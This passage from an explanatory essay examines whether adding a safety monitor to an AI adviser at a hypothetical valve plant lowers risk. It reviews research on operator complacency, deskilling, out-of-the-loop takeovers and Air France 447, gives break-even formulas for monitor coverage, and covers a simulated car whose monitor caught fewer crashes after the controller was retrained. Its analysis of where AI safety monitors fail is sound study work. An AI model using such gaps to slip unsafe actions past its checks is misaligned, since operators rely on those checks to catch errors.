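A quiet task and a long session may also affect people differently. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate disengagement, in which a person gives the task fewer mental resources, from reduced vigilance. Twelve people watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes and judged whether each autopilot change followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart.

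After a long wait, people responded a little more slowly, moved their eyes less and held each gaze for longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and held each gaze for a shorter time. The opposite effects on gaze duration are good evidence that waiting and time on task act through different processes.

Accuracy averaged about 90 per cent and did not fall during the session, and responses did not slow, so only the eye data suggest that vigilance fell. However, Ficarella and colleagues excluded trials with no response, about one in ten by their count, and these may include the worst lapses. A statistical model using eye movements from just before a change could predict whether the response would be fast or slow with at most 56 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is far too inaccurate for a control room to judge whether a particular operator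 is still attentive.

### The colonoscopy studies

Paying attention doesn't make up for lost skill. An operator can be alert and suspicious of the AI's advice and still not know what position the valve should be in.

The best-known study of AI and skill loss is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 but still did some examinations without it, depending on the date.

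The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. This fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than chance or lost skill could also explain the fall. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, treats the finding as a signal to investigate because it comes from a single before-and-after study. The study had no comparison centre without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The centres' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and hurried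 doctors may find fewer adenomas. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not capture.

Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, such software raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If it helped the Polish doctors too, something was lowering detection in examinations both with and without AI. That could have been lost skill, but busier clinics or lower-risk patients would have had the same effect.

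Even if the AI did cause the fall, it may have changed the doctors' habits of attention rather than reduced their skill. The doctors were experienced, and three months seems a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have become used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively on days without them. They might lose this habit within days of switching the software off.

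*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. It recorded the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

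| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and both Norwegian intervals include 1. The Polish percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below both intervals, so the Norwegian results also count against a loss as large as the Polish one, at least for polyps of this size.

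The 36.3 per cent among the less experienced doctors probably doesn't reflect a lasting improvement. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations each after the AI was removed, and these three had found fewer polyps from the start. For the other four, the rate was 37.5 per cent before AI and 38.8 per cent afterwards. The three doctors' rate fell from 24.7 to 17.9 per cent, but their 56 examinations without AI are too few to show whether they had lost skill.

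Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and no separate group worked without AI throughout. Its measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss any decline in doctors' ability to spot them, yet in one of the randomised trials the AI's benefit came mainly from adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres, including very small ones. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have relied on it.

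The two studies leave it uncertain whether using an AI adviser for a few months erodes skill, and neither covers years of use. Operators at the valve plant might also lose more skill than doctors in an endoscopy clinic. A doctor using AI still steers the camera and watches the screen in every examination, while an operator who accepts a recommended setting gets very little practice in the judgement needed to choose one.

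### What the monitor adds in the valve plant

The AI adviser could cause all of these problems without a monitor, because it is reliable and does part of the operator's work. The monitor makes them worse in a few ways.

Before the plant installed the monitor, its five operators stopped 70 unsafe recommendations a year, or 14 each. Each time, an operator found the error by checking the plant, and so learned that checking was worthwhile. The monitor now flags most of these errors first. Even if operators check as thoroughly as before, they will find only about seven errors a year under a green light, or between one and two each. They still see from the alerts that the AI makes mistakes, but they also see that the monitor catches them. After a year, an operator has good reason to think that checking under a green light achieves nothing.

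Operators may keep opening the temperature display out of habit, as the students kept uncovering the circuit boards. But on a quiet night with no alert, tired and bored operators are less likely to take in what it shows. If they stop working out their own setting before accepting the AI's, they lose most of their practice. Of the roughly 2,000 recommendations each operator receives a year, only about 57 come with an alert, and another 40 come while the monitor is out of service.

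The company could go further and send every unflagged recommendation straight to the valve, so that operators see only the flagged ones and those made while the monitor is off. The AI would then be controlling the valve most of the time instead of advising. Managers might like this because it would relieve operators of about 9,500 decisions a year, almost all of them routine.

This arrangement makes reduced checking a company policy. All ten unsafe recommendations that the monitor misses would reach the valve, compared with three if operators checked as before. Each operator would go from 2,000 decisions a year to about 97, and more than half of those would come with an alert. Operators would no longer see the ordinary cases that show what a normal setting looks like at half load on a cold morning. They would also face each difficult case without having followed what happened in the hours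 before it.

When operators handle only the cases that the monitor flags, it is difficult to tell whether they are getting worse. Suppose that operators working unaided choose a bad setting in 2 per cent of ordinary situations and 10 per cent of the situations that the monitor flags, which gives an overall error rate of about 2.2 per cent. If they then handle only flagged cases, their recorded error rate rises to 10 per cent, although their skill has not changed. A manager could mistake this for skill loss. Real skill loss could also go unnoticed, because there would be no earlier error rate for flagged cases to compare with. To avoid both mistakes, the plant would have to record how operators handle hard cases before it limits them to flagged ones.

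### When checking less makes sense

Gouraud and colleagues point out that complacency can be a strategy rather than a mistake. An operator with several tasks can get more done overall by checking a reliable system less and spending the time on something that needs it more.

Suppose a full check of a recommendation takes five minutes. Without the monitor, checking all 10,000 recommendations takes about 833 hours a year and stops 70 unsafe ones, or one for every 12 hours of checking. With the monitor, checking the 9,518 recommendations that get a green light takes about 793 hours and stops seven unsafe ones, or one for every 113 hours. Each hour of checking therefore stops about a tenth as many unsafe recommendations. The plant might be safer if operators could spend some of that time finding leaking pipes or failing pumps.

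Less human checking worked well in MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial of nearly 106,000 women. AI sorted the mammograms so that most went to one radiologist instead of the usual two. Sánchez reports that reading work fell by 44 per cent, while radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports reducing human checks but not removing them. It also doesn't show whether the radiologists would read as well without the AI.

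The circuit-board experiment can also support this argument. Students working alone found about 80 per cent of the 96 defects, or roughly 77. The robot marked 91, and the students working with it found an average of 3.3 more, for a total of about 94. Even if the students with a robot partner had made less effort, the two together would have missed far fewer defects than a person alone.

The valve calculation, however, includes only the errors that checking stops. Checking also keeps operators up to date on the state of the plant and gives them practice, both of which help when the AI fails. The best amount of checking is therefore higher than the hours alone suggest. It also depends on how much harm an error could do. If an unsafe setting could wreck a heat exchanger, preventing that may be worth 113 hours of an operator's time.

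People also don't always spend the time they save on something useful. In the chemical-production experiment that Cymek reviews, people who checked less because their partner was reliable put no extra effort into the task that was theirs alone. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's results are hard to explain as an efficient strategy too, because people checked automation with constant reliability very differently from automation with varying reliability, even though both had about the same average failure rate.

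### How to tell the explanations apart

If these explanations differ, they should lead to different predictions about when performance falls and recovers. The predictions below follow from the definitions, but no one has tested them together in a control room.

| Explanation | When performance should fall | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort because another checker exists | Once operators can see that the other checker is reliable | Knowing that nothing else is checking |
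| Complacency | As the system builds up a record of success | A recent failure that operators know about |
| Falling vigilance | Within a shift, mostly in quiet periods | A break or a change of task |
| Skill loss | After months with little practice | Practice |
| Sensible economy | Whenever the risk is low | A rise in the risk |

The periods when the monitor is out of service offer a simple test of whether an operator is saving effort sensibly. The operator can see that the light is grey, and advice is then about ten times as likely to be unsafe as under a green light, so a sensible operator should check it much more thoroughly. One who gives the same quick glance under either light is probably complacent or hasn't noticed the change. The plant could tell which by asking the operator, straight after a decision, what colour the light was.

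If an operator opened the temperature display but can't say what it showed, they didn't take it in, and the plant's log of opened displays overstates how well operators check. The plant should also measure what else operators do with the time they save. If they find more faults elsewhere when they check the AI less, that strengthens the case that checking less is a sensible use of their time.

To test for skill loss, instructors have to rule out inattention. They could tell rested operators that the AI and the monitor are both off, then ask them to set the valve in a series of simulated situations. Operators who do as well as they did before the monitor was added have kept their skill, so any unsafe advice they accept at work has another cause. Those who do worse have probably lost skill. Instructors can't separate the two causes with an unannounced fault in the simulator, because an operator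 might miss it through either inattention or lost skill.

None of these tests separates the monitor's effect from that of the AI adviser. A company with several similar plants could separate them by giving every plant the adviser and installing the monitor at different, randomly chosen times. If operators checked less or lost unaided skill at each plant soon after its monitor was installed, but not at plants that didn't have one yet, the monitor would be the likely cause.

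## Manual intervention after an alert

Operators can check less and practise less for months without doing any harm, because nearly all the advice they accept is sound. These habits do harm when the monitor raises an alert and somebody has to run the plant by hand.

Suppose the valve plant's river thermometer starts to fail one night. The water is at 12 °C, but the reading drifts down towards 1 °C. Colder water removes more heat, so the AI recommends closing the valve from 60 per cent open to 40, and the operator accepts. When the reading leaves the range of the training data, the monitor raises an alert and withholds the next recommendation. By now the outlet temperature is rising and will reach its limit in six minutes.

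### From the alert to the valve

An operator who is out of the loop may be slow to detect a failure, to decide whether to intervene and to find the right action, or may not manage it at all, according to Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. In a plant with a monitor, the deciding includes working out what the alert means, so it helps to divide the takeover into five steps:

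| Step | What the valve operator does | Situation awareness | Part of the mental model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | Sees that the light is red, not grey or green | Perception | The monitor's states |
| Rebuild a picture of the process | Reads the outlet temperature, flow and load, and connects them | Perception, then understanding | The cooling system |
| Decide whether the AI or the monitor is wrong | Compares the river reading with a second thermometer | Understanding | The AI, the monitor and the sensors they share |
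| Choose an action | Estimates what the temperature will do at 60 per cent | Projection | The cooling system and its delays |
| Carry it out | Sets the valve and confirms that the flow rises | Perception, then projection | The controls and their modes |

The monitor helps most with the first step, though a warning can draw attention away from the process. Gouraud and colleagues recall the crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 whose crew were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. Similarly, a valve operator could spend a minute reading the alert's explanation while the outlet temperature climbs.

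The second step depends heavily on what the operator was doing earlier in the night. An operator who has followed the process remembers that the temperature was steady with the valve at 60 per cent and began to rise soon after the valve moved to 40. One who has only been approving recommendations has to think of checking the trend display to find this out.

The third step is harder than it sounds because the fault is in the thermometer that both the AI and the monitor use. The AI recommended a reasonable setting for water at 1 °C, and the monitor correctly detected an unusual reading. About two in three of this monitor's alerts are false alarms, so an operator who considers only the AI and the monitor could reasonably suspect another false alarm and leave the valve where it is. To spot the fault, the operator has to understand the process well enough to find it odd that the outlet temperature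 is rising when the river is supposed to be nearly freezing.

An operator can choose the right action and still make a mistake in carrying it out. Endsley's list of accidents involving automation includes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which may have happened because the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. Gouraud and colleagues add that the selection button showed which unit was in use, but the display did not.

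Operators trained to stabilise the cooling first won't follow this order exactly. They may open the valve a little straight away, which gives them more time for the second and third steps.

### The time condition

Let *N* be the time the operator needs to notice the alert, *U* the time to understand the situation (the second and third steps) and *A* the time to choose and carry out an action. If *T* is the time left before harm when the alert appears, the takeover succeeds only if

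*N* + *U* + *A* < *T*.

In the thermometer example, *T* is six minutes. An operator who has followed the process needs 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 minutes, which leaves one minute to spare. An operator who has not followed it needs 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 minutes, so the temperature passes its limit a minute before the valve takes effect. Both operators notice the alert equally fast and know how to set the valve. If the second operator had also lost skill and needed three minutes to act, the total would be eight minutes.

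These totals are averages, and comparing only averages with the deadline overstates how reliably the first operator would meet it. If each operator's total time followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one minute, the first operator would miss the six-minute deadline about 16 per cent of the time and the second about 84 per cent.

The condition also shows how a working monitor could fail to help. Without a monitor, an operator who was following the process might take three minutes to notice the rising temperature, for a total of 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 minutes. The alert cuts the noticing time by two minutes. But if operators stop following the process because the monitor is there, they take two minutes longer to understand the problem, and the total is again seven minutes. In general, the monitor speeds up a takeover only if it shortens *N* by more than it lengthens *U* and *A* combined.

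The other way to meet the condition is to raise the alert earlier. If the monitor had raised its alert two minutes sooner, *T* would have been eight minutes, and the second operator would on average have finished with a minute left. An earlier alert requires a tighter limit, which causes more false alarms.

### Slower decisions after an expert system fails

The two-minute delay in understanding is invented, but a well-known experiment found a similar delay. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave students a navigation task and an expert system, a type of AI program that applies rules taken from human experts. They varied how much control the students kept over the decisions. Then the expert system failed, and the students had to decide without it.

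Students with less control had lower situation awareness, which was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where students still shared in the decisions, than under full automation. Perceived workload did not differ significantly, so asking students how hard they were working would not have revealed the problem.

Endsley and Kiris thought awareness was lower most likely because people had shifted from active to passive processing. A student who has to pick a route must work out how the facts bear on the choice, while one who watches a system pick it can take in the same facts without connecting them. The same difference applies to the valve operator, who can either work out a setting or approve one.

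The experiment resembles the use of an AI adviser more closely than most automation research does, because the machine helped with decisions. But it had no safety monitor, and the students had no other task. Results differed in later work from the same line of research. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study of a dynamic control task by Endsley and David Kaber, more automation was associated with higher situation awareness and made almost no difference to manual performance after a failure.

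### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

Because single experiments disagreed, researchers pooled their results. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them published with Huiyang Li. "DOA" stands for degree of automation. The "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, is the idea that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails.

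The meta-analysis divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it covered a later stage or did more of the work within a stage. The researchers found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by outcome, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties.

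They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. When there are no ties, it is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher outcome, and −1 that it always went with a lower one. The averages were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
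|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance on the main task after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit of automation in routine work is well supported, but its harm to manual performance after a failure is less certain. More automation made manual performance worse in five of the nine experiments, had practically no relation to it in three, and improved it in one. The average tau of −0.34 was significantly below zero in a one-sided test (p = 0.031), but a two-sided test would have given about 0.06. The average also shows only the direction in which results tended to go, not how many seconds or errors were involved.

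The most relevant evidence for AI advice comes from six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped choose the action. Across these experiments, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that the danger grows sharply when automation starts choosing actions. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured manual performance after a failure, with values of −0.82 and −1.

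By this classification, an AI adviser that recommends a valve setting is on the riskier side of the boundary, even though the operator makes the decision. The monitor is on the safer side because it checks a recommendation without proposing another. Adding the monitor should therefore harm manual intervention less than adding the adviser did, but only if operators keep working out their own settings. If they stop because they rely on the monitor's green light, they have handed the choice of action to the adviser, even though the adviser itself has not changed.

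### Contrary results from nuclear control rooms

Students took part in all but four of the pooled experiments, and licensed operators might cope better than students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Licensed crews used a computerised procedure system to follow realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation.

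Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload and performance in handling a failure did not change significantly. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) presented this experiment alongside three others in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the slides from an earlier talk. In one of those three, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. Participants in that experiment worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system, and the slides are inconsistent about whether most of them were engineers or licensed operators.

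Another study automated much more of the work. The automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when something failed. Process experts searched the recordings for moments when a crew was out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. The researchers examined these in detail and concluded that the decline they had expected had not occurred. The remaining study tried to classify realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Almost any ranking was possible depending on the formula, so Jamieson and Skraaning asked whether degree of automation is a real property of complex work.

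Wickens and colleagues had five objections to the experiment with licensed crews:

- The wrong thing failed. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system did not close, while the procedure system that was supposed to be the automation kept working. An aid that stays available should help people deal with a plant fault.
- The awareness measure asked which plant parameters were important, not what their current values were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
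- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
- With eight crews, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in failure performance.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated some of this criticism. They reply in their slides that similar methods had detected expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory, and that the awareness measure responded to changes in the scenarios. Both points are fair, but neither answers the first objection, which matters most here. After an alert in the valve plant, the AI's advice is suspect or missing, and the crews did not face that situation.

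*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) argues that the usual definition of automation failure is too narrow, using examples of aviation events in which the automation did not simply break down. The thermometer example supports this argument, because the AI and the monitor both work as designed and the fault is in the plant's equipment, but from the operator's point of view the advice has failed. A test that counts only sudden, unexplained breakdowns of the AI would leave out such cases.

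The dispute is partly about whether findings from simple tasks generalize. Jamieson and Skraaning hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory findings cannot predict performance in them. Some evidence in the meta-analysis itself supports them. Three of its experiments with military or professional participants measured situation awareness, and none found that automation significantly changed it. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, also found little sign of a penalty in a complex control environment. Workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted operation, and performance was most consistent at the highest level. But a disruption isn't necessarily an automation failure, so Wickens and colleagues' first objection may apply there as well.

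Laboratory experiments give moderate support to the idea that people who have handed over decisions perform worse when they have to take over again. No good test has shown whether licensed crews are immune or are affected as students are. A non-significant result from eight crews is compatible with no effect and with one large enough to use up the valve operator's spare minute. A plant therefore has to time its own operators without the advice, because it can't take *U* from the meta-analysis or assume that experience will keep *U* small.

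### Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) cites the crash as an example of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which operators could not tell what had caused a failure or how to resolve it. No AI was involved, but the flight computers acted similarly to a safety monitor that rejects its inputs and hands control to the operator.

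According to the French investigation, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the computers stopped using them. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the protection that normally prevents a stall. Within seconds, the two pilots had to fly by hand, at night and in turbulence, at an altitude where the controls are sensitive and they had hardly any practice flying manually.

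The pilots noticed the handover immediately and the wrong speed readings soon afterwards, so the first step of the takeover succeeded. The pilot at the controls then raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled less than a minute after the autopilot had disconnected. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall and mostly kept the nose up when they needed to lower it. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half into the emergency and didn't identify the stall either.

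The third step, deciding which machine to believe, was unusually difficult in the cockpit. The crew had just learned that some of their instruments were wrong. Later, when the measured speed became very low, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data too, and the stall warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, the correct action, could then bring the warning back and so appear to cause the problem.

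The 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the disconnection and the impact overstate how long the crew had to act, because the required action changed during that time. For most of the first minute, they needed only to hold a normal pitch and thrust until the speed readings returned, which happened within about a minute. After the stall, they had to recognise it and push the nose down, and the time left for that shrank as the aircraft fell. A single deadline *T* can therefore mislead, so plant staff should estimate how long each possible action would still work.

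The pilots of Flight 447 had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and other crews who had met the same fault kept control of their aircraft. Tsamados and colleagues describe the operators in such accidents as powerless to act, which goes too far for this flight. Flight 447 shows that a prompt, unmistakable handover can still leave people without the understanding they need. It can't show how often this happens, and it does not isolate the effect of supervising an autopilot, since training, warning design and the pilots' teamwork all contributed.

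### How long takeovers take on ships and in cars

Measured takeover times for other kinds of automation vary enormously. In their review *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) report that people in automated vehicles need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take control. They add that the person then has to understand the situation, assess the risk and choose a correct action. The 27 seconds mostly cover the early steps, so they are only part of *N* + *U* + *A*.

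*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) collects several results for ships. First experiments with highly automated inland vessels suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. According to a survey about conventional merchant ships, responding and regaining situation awareness can take several minutes, partly because people may have to walk to the controls. In a controlled study of remote supervision, operators did worse with three vessels than with one, and their performance differed materially depending on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond. None of these numbers transfers directly to a cooling system, but the last result supports the general form of the time condition.

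Christensen and colleagues also built a system for the period between an alert and the human takeover. It follows a draft international code for autonomous ships, which requires a vessel outside its tested conditions to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to override it immediately. After an alert, a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) receives a camera image of the harbour with several possible short routes drawn on it, which other software has already limited to open water. The model selects one cautious route or keeps the vessel where it is, and the operator can take over with a joystick at any moment.

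In the time condition, such a manoeuvre is meant to increase *T* without changing *N*, *U* or *A*. The model can use clues that ordinary collision avoidance misses, such as a flag showing that divers are in the water. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. The system's choices matched people's judgements more closely than simple rules based only on geometry did, and they kept the vessel farther from fires.

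These results are about the vessel's behaviour between the alert and the operator's takeover. One trial on the water confirmed that the whole chain worked, from the alert through the fallback manoeuvre to the joystick takeover. The researchers also ran a formative study of the handover display with operators, to improve its design. Such a study can reveal a confusing screen, but it can't establish how quickly operators understand what the vessel is doing, or whether a fallback that usually chooses well makes them slower to take the joystick.

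## When the monitor lowers risk and when it does not

Whether the valve plant was right to install a monitor depends on how often operators complete a takeover after a genuine alert, and on how often they still catch unsafe advice when there is no alert. Even with an excellent detector, the plant can end up with more unsafe valve settings than it had before.

### The break-even condition

A first calculation needs four numbers, each a share of some or all of the AI's unsafe recommendations:

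- *h* is the share that operators stopped before the plant had a monitor.
- *c* is the monitor's coverage, the share that it flags.
- *r* is the share of flagged cases that operators resolve.
- *u* is the share of unflagged cases that operators still catch.

Stopping, resolving and catching must all mean here that the valve ends up at a safe setting in time. If the plant needs a setting of 60 per cent, the AI recommends 20 and the operator responds to the monitor's alert by choosing 25, the operator has complied with the alert but hasn't resolved the case.

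With the monitor running, operators stop a share *cr* of the unsafe advice after an alert and a share (1 − *c*)*u* without one. The monitor therefore reduces the number of unsafe outcomes if

*cr* + (1 − *c*)*u* > *h*.

The valve plant's AI gives 100 unsafe recommendations a year, and *h* is 0.70, so 30 got through before the monitor arrived. The results with a monitor vary widely:

| *c* | *r* | *u* | Stopped after an alert | Stopped without an alert | Unsafe outcomes |
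|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | – | 70 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 85.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 72 | 3 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 63 | 3 | 34 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 48 | 12 | 40 |

The left side of the condition is a weighted average of *r* and *u*, so it can exceed *h* only if at least one of them does. A monitor gives operators no reason to check unflagged advice more carefully than before, so *u* will rarely be above *h*. The condition therefore usually requires *r* to be above *h*, which means operators have to do better after an alert than they did when they had to find the error themselves.

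Even after an alert has identified a problem, slow takeovers and faded skills can lower *r*. Less careful checking can lower *u*. The table's rows are hypothetical scenarios rather than forecasts.

### How coverage changes what matters

Solving the condition for *r* gives the lowest success rate after alerts at which the monitor breaks even:

*r* = (*h* − (1 − *c*)*u*) / *c*.

| Coverage | *u* = 0.7 | *u* = 0.3 | *u* = 0 |
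|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.97 | Impossible |
| 48% | 0.70 | Impossible | Impossible |

At 90 per cent coverage, the monitor can help even if operators never catch an unflagged error, as long as they resolve more than 78 per cent of the flagged ones. A fall of 10 percentage points in the share of flagged errors they resolve (*r*) adds nine unsafe outcomes a year, while the same fall in the share of unflagged errors they catch (*u*) adds only one. At 60 per cent coverage, these falls add six and four unsafe outcomes respectively. Below 50 per cent, a fall in *u* adds more unsafe outcomes than an equal fall in *r*.

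The last row has about the same coverage as the three monitors in the runway test. Even a monitor this weak can help. If operators resolved 95 per cent of flagged cases and still caught 70 per cent of the rest, unsafe outcomes would fall from 30 to 18. If they began to treat the absence of a flag as approval and *u* fell to 0.3, unsafe outcomes would rise to about 39. A weak monitor is therefore worth having only where operators keep checking unflagged cases almost as carefully as they would without it, which is hard to ask of people who have just been given a monitor.

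### False alarms and unequal harm

The condition covers only unsafe advice, but a false alarm can also lead to an unsafe outcome if the operator discards a sound recommendation and chooses a bad setting. Let *q* be the share of false alarms that end this way. The valve monitor raises 198 false alarms a year, which add 198*q* unsafe outcomes a year.

In the best case in the first table, with 7.5 unsafe outcomes, a *q* of 2 per cent adds about four. A *q* of 10 per cent adds about 20 and brings the total to 27, which removes nearly all the monitor's benefit. In the case with 25 unsafe outcomes, any *q* above about 2.5 per cent makes the plant worse off than without a monitor. Operators should usually do better after a false alarm than after a genuine one, because the AI's recommendation is sound when the alarm is false and they can compare their own setting with it. They lose that advantage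 if the monitor withholds the recommendation.

The condition also treats all unsafe outcomes as equally harmful. An error that raises no alert may run for hours before anyone notices the outlet temperature, so it could easily do more damage. If it does five times as much, the annual harm before the monitor, when operators stopped 70 per cent of both kinds of error, was 27 + (3 × 5) = 42 units. With the monitor, and with *c* = 0.9, *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.3, it is 18 + (7 × 5) = 53. Harm rises by about a quarter even though the number of unsafe outcomes falls from 30 to 25.

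### Errors that get past both checks

A careful operator who caught 70 per cent of errors overall will probably catch a smaller share of the errors the monitor misses. Those errors are plausible ones, such as a setting of 40 per cent when the plant needs 60, and they are hard for people to spot too.

Before the monitor was installed, operators may have stopped 68 of the 90 errors it now flags but only two of the other ten, which still gives an overall rate of 70 per cent. In that case, *u* is at most 0.2, even if operators check as much as before. With *r* = 0.95, the plant would have 12.5 unsafe outcomes a year instead of the 7.5 it expected. A manager who compared a *u* of 0.2 with an *h* of 0.7 might also blame complacency for a gap that existed before the monitor.

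The break-even condition still holds, provided the plant measures *u* on the errors that the monitor misses and does not use a value measured on a different set of errors.

A shared fault produces the same dependence more directly. One dirty flow sensor can feed wrong readings to the AI, the monitor and the operator's display for hours, so the resulting errors come in groups. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found signs of grouping in records of AI agents that write software or carry out other multi-step tasks. Statistical models that used earlier errors predicted later ones better than matched models without that history. The analysis is exploratory, and an agent that builds on its own mistakes is quite different from an adviser that calculates each setting afresh.

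If errors come in groups, an *r* of 0.8 could mean that operators handle four disturbances out of five well and get nearly every decision wrong in the fifth. That is more dangerous than the same number of isolated errors spread over a year, because repeated bad settings leave the plant no time to recover.

### A safer controller in a less safe car

Coverage also depends on which errors the AI makes, and those change with training. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) shows this with a simulated self-driving car. The car had no human supervisor and its monitor braked automatically, so the experiment concerns only the relationship between the AI and the monitor.

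A neural network called the controller drove the car. The monitor was conventional software with its own laser sensor. It tracked objects in front of the car, estimated their relative speed and braked when the car got so close to one that it could not otherwise stop safely. The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and never changed the monitor. They built 2,400 scenarios by combining 150 trips through a simulated town with four levels of traffic, then making four random variations of each combination.

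Every controller first drove each scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same actions with the monitor on, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, so each crash was paired with a monitored run. They defined coverage as the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. This corresponds to *c* × *r* in the valve plant, with the brakes taking the operator's place.

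C2 and C5 were the two safest controllers on their own. In each cell below, the first number is for C2 and the second for C5:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50, 0.29 | 76%, 57% | 0.120, 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48, 0.32 | 73%, 54% | 0.130, 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69, 0.51 | 75%, 60% | 0.173, 0.204 |
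| Twice as many of both | 0.74, 0.55 | 74%, 60% | 0.192, 0.220 |

C5 drove better than C2 at every level of traffic, but with the monitor added, the car crashed more often under C5. In default traffic, the extra training cut the controller's own crashes by 42 per cent, but the share that the monitor failed to prevent rose from 24 to 43 per cent, which slightly outweighed the improvement. An engineer who measured coverage with C2 and assumed it was the same for C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic levels, whereas the simulation produced 0.174.

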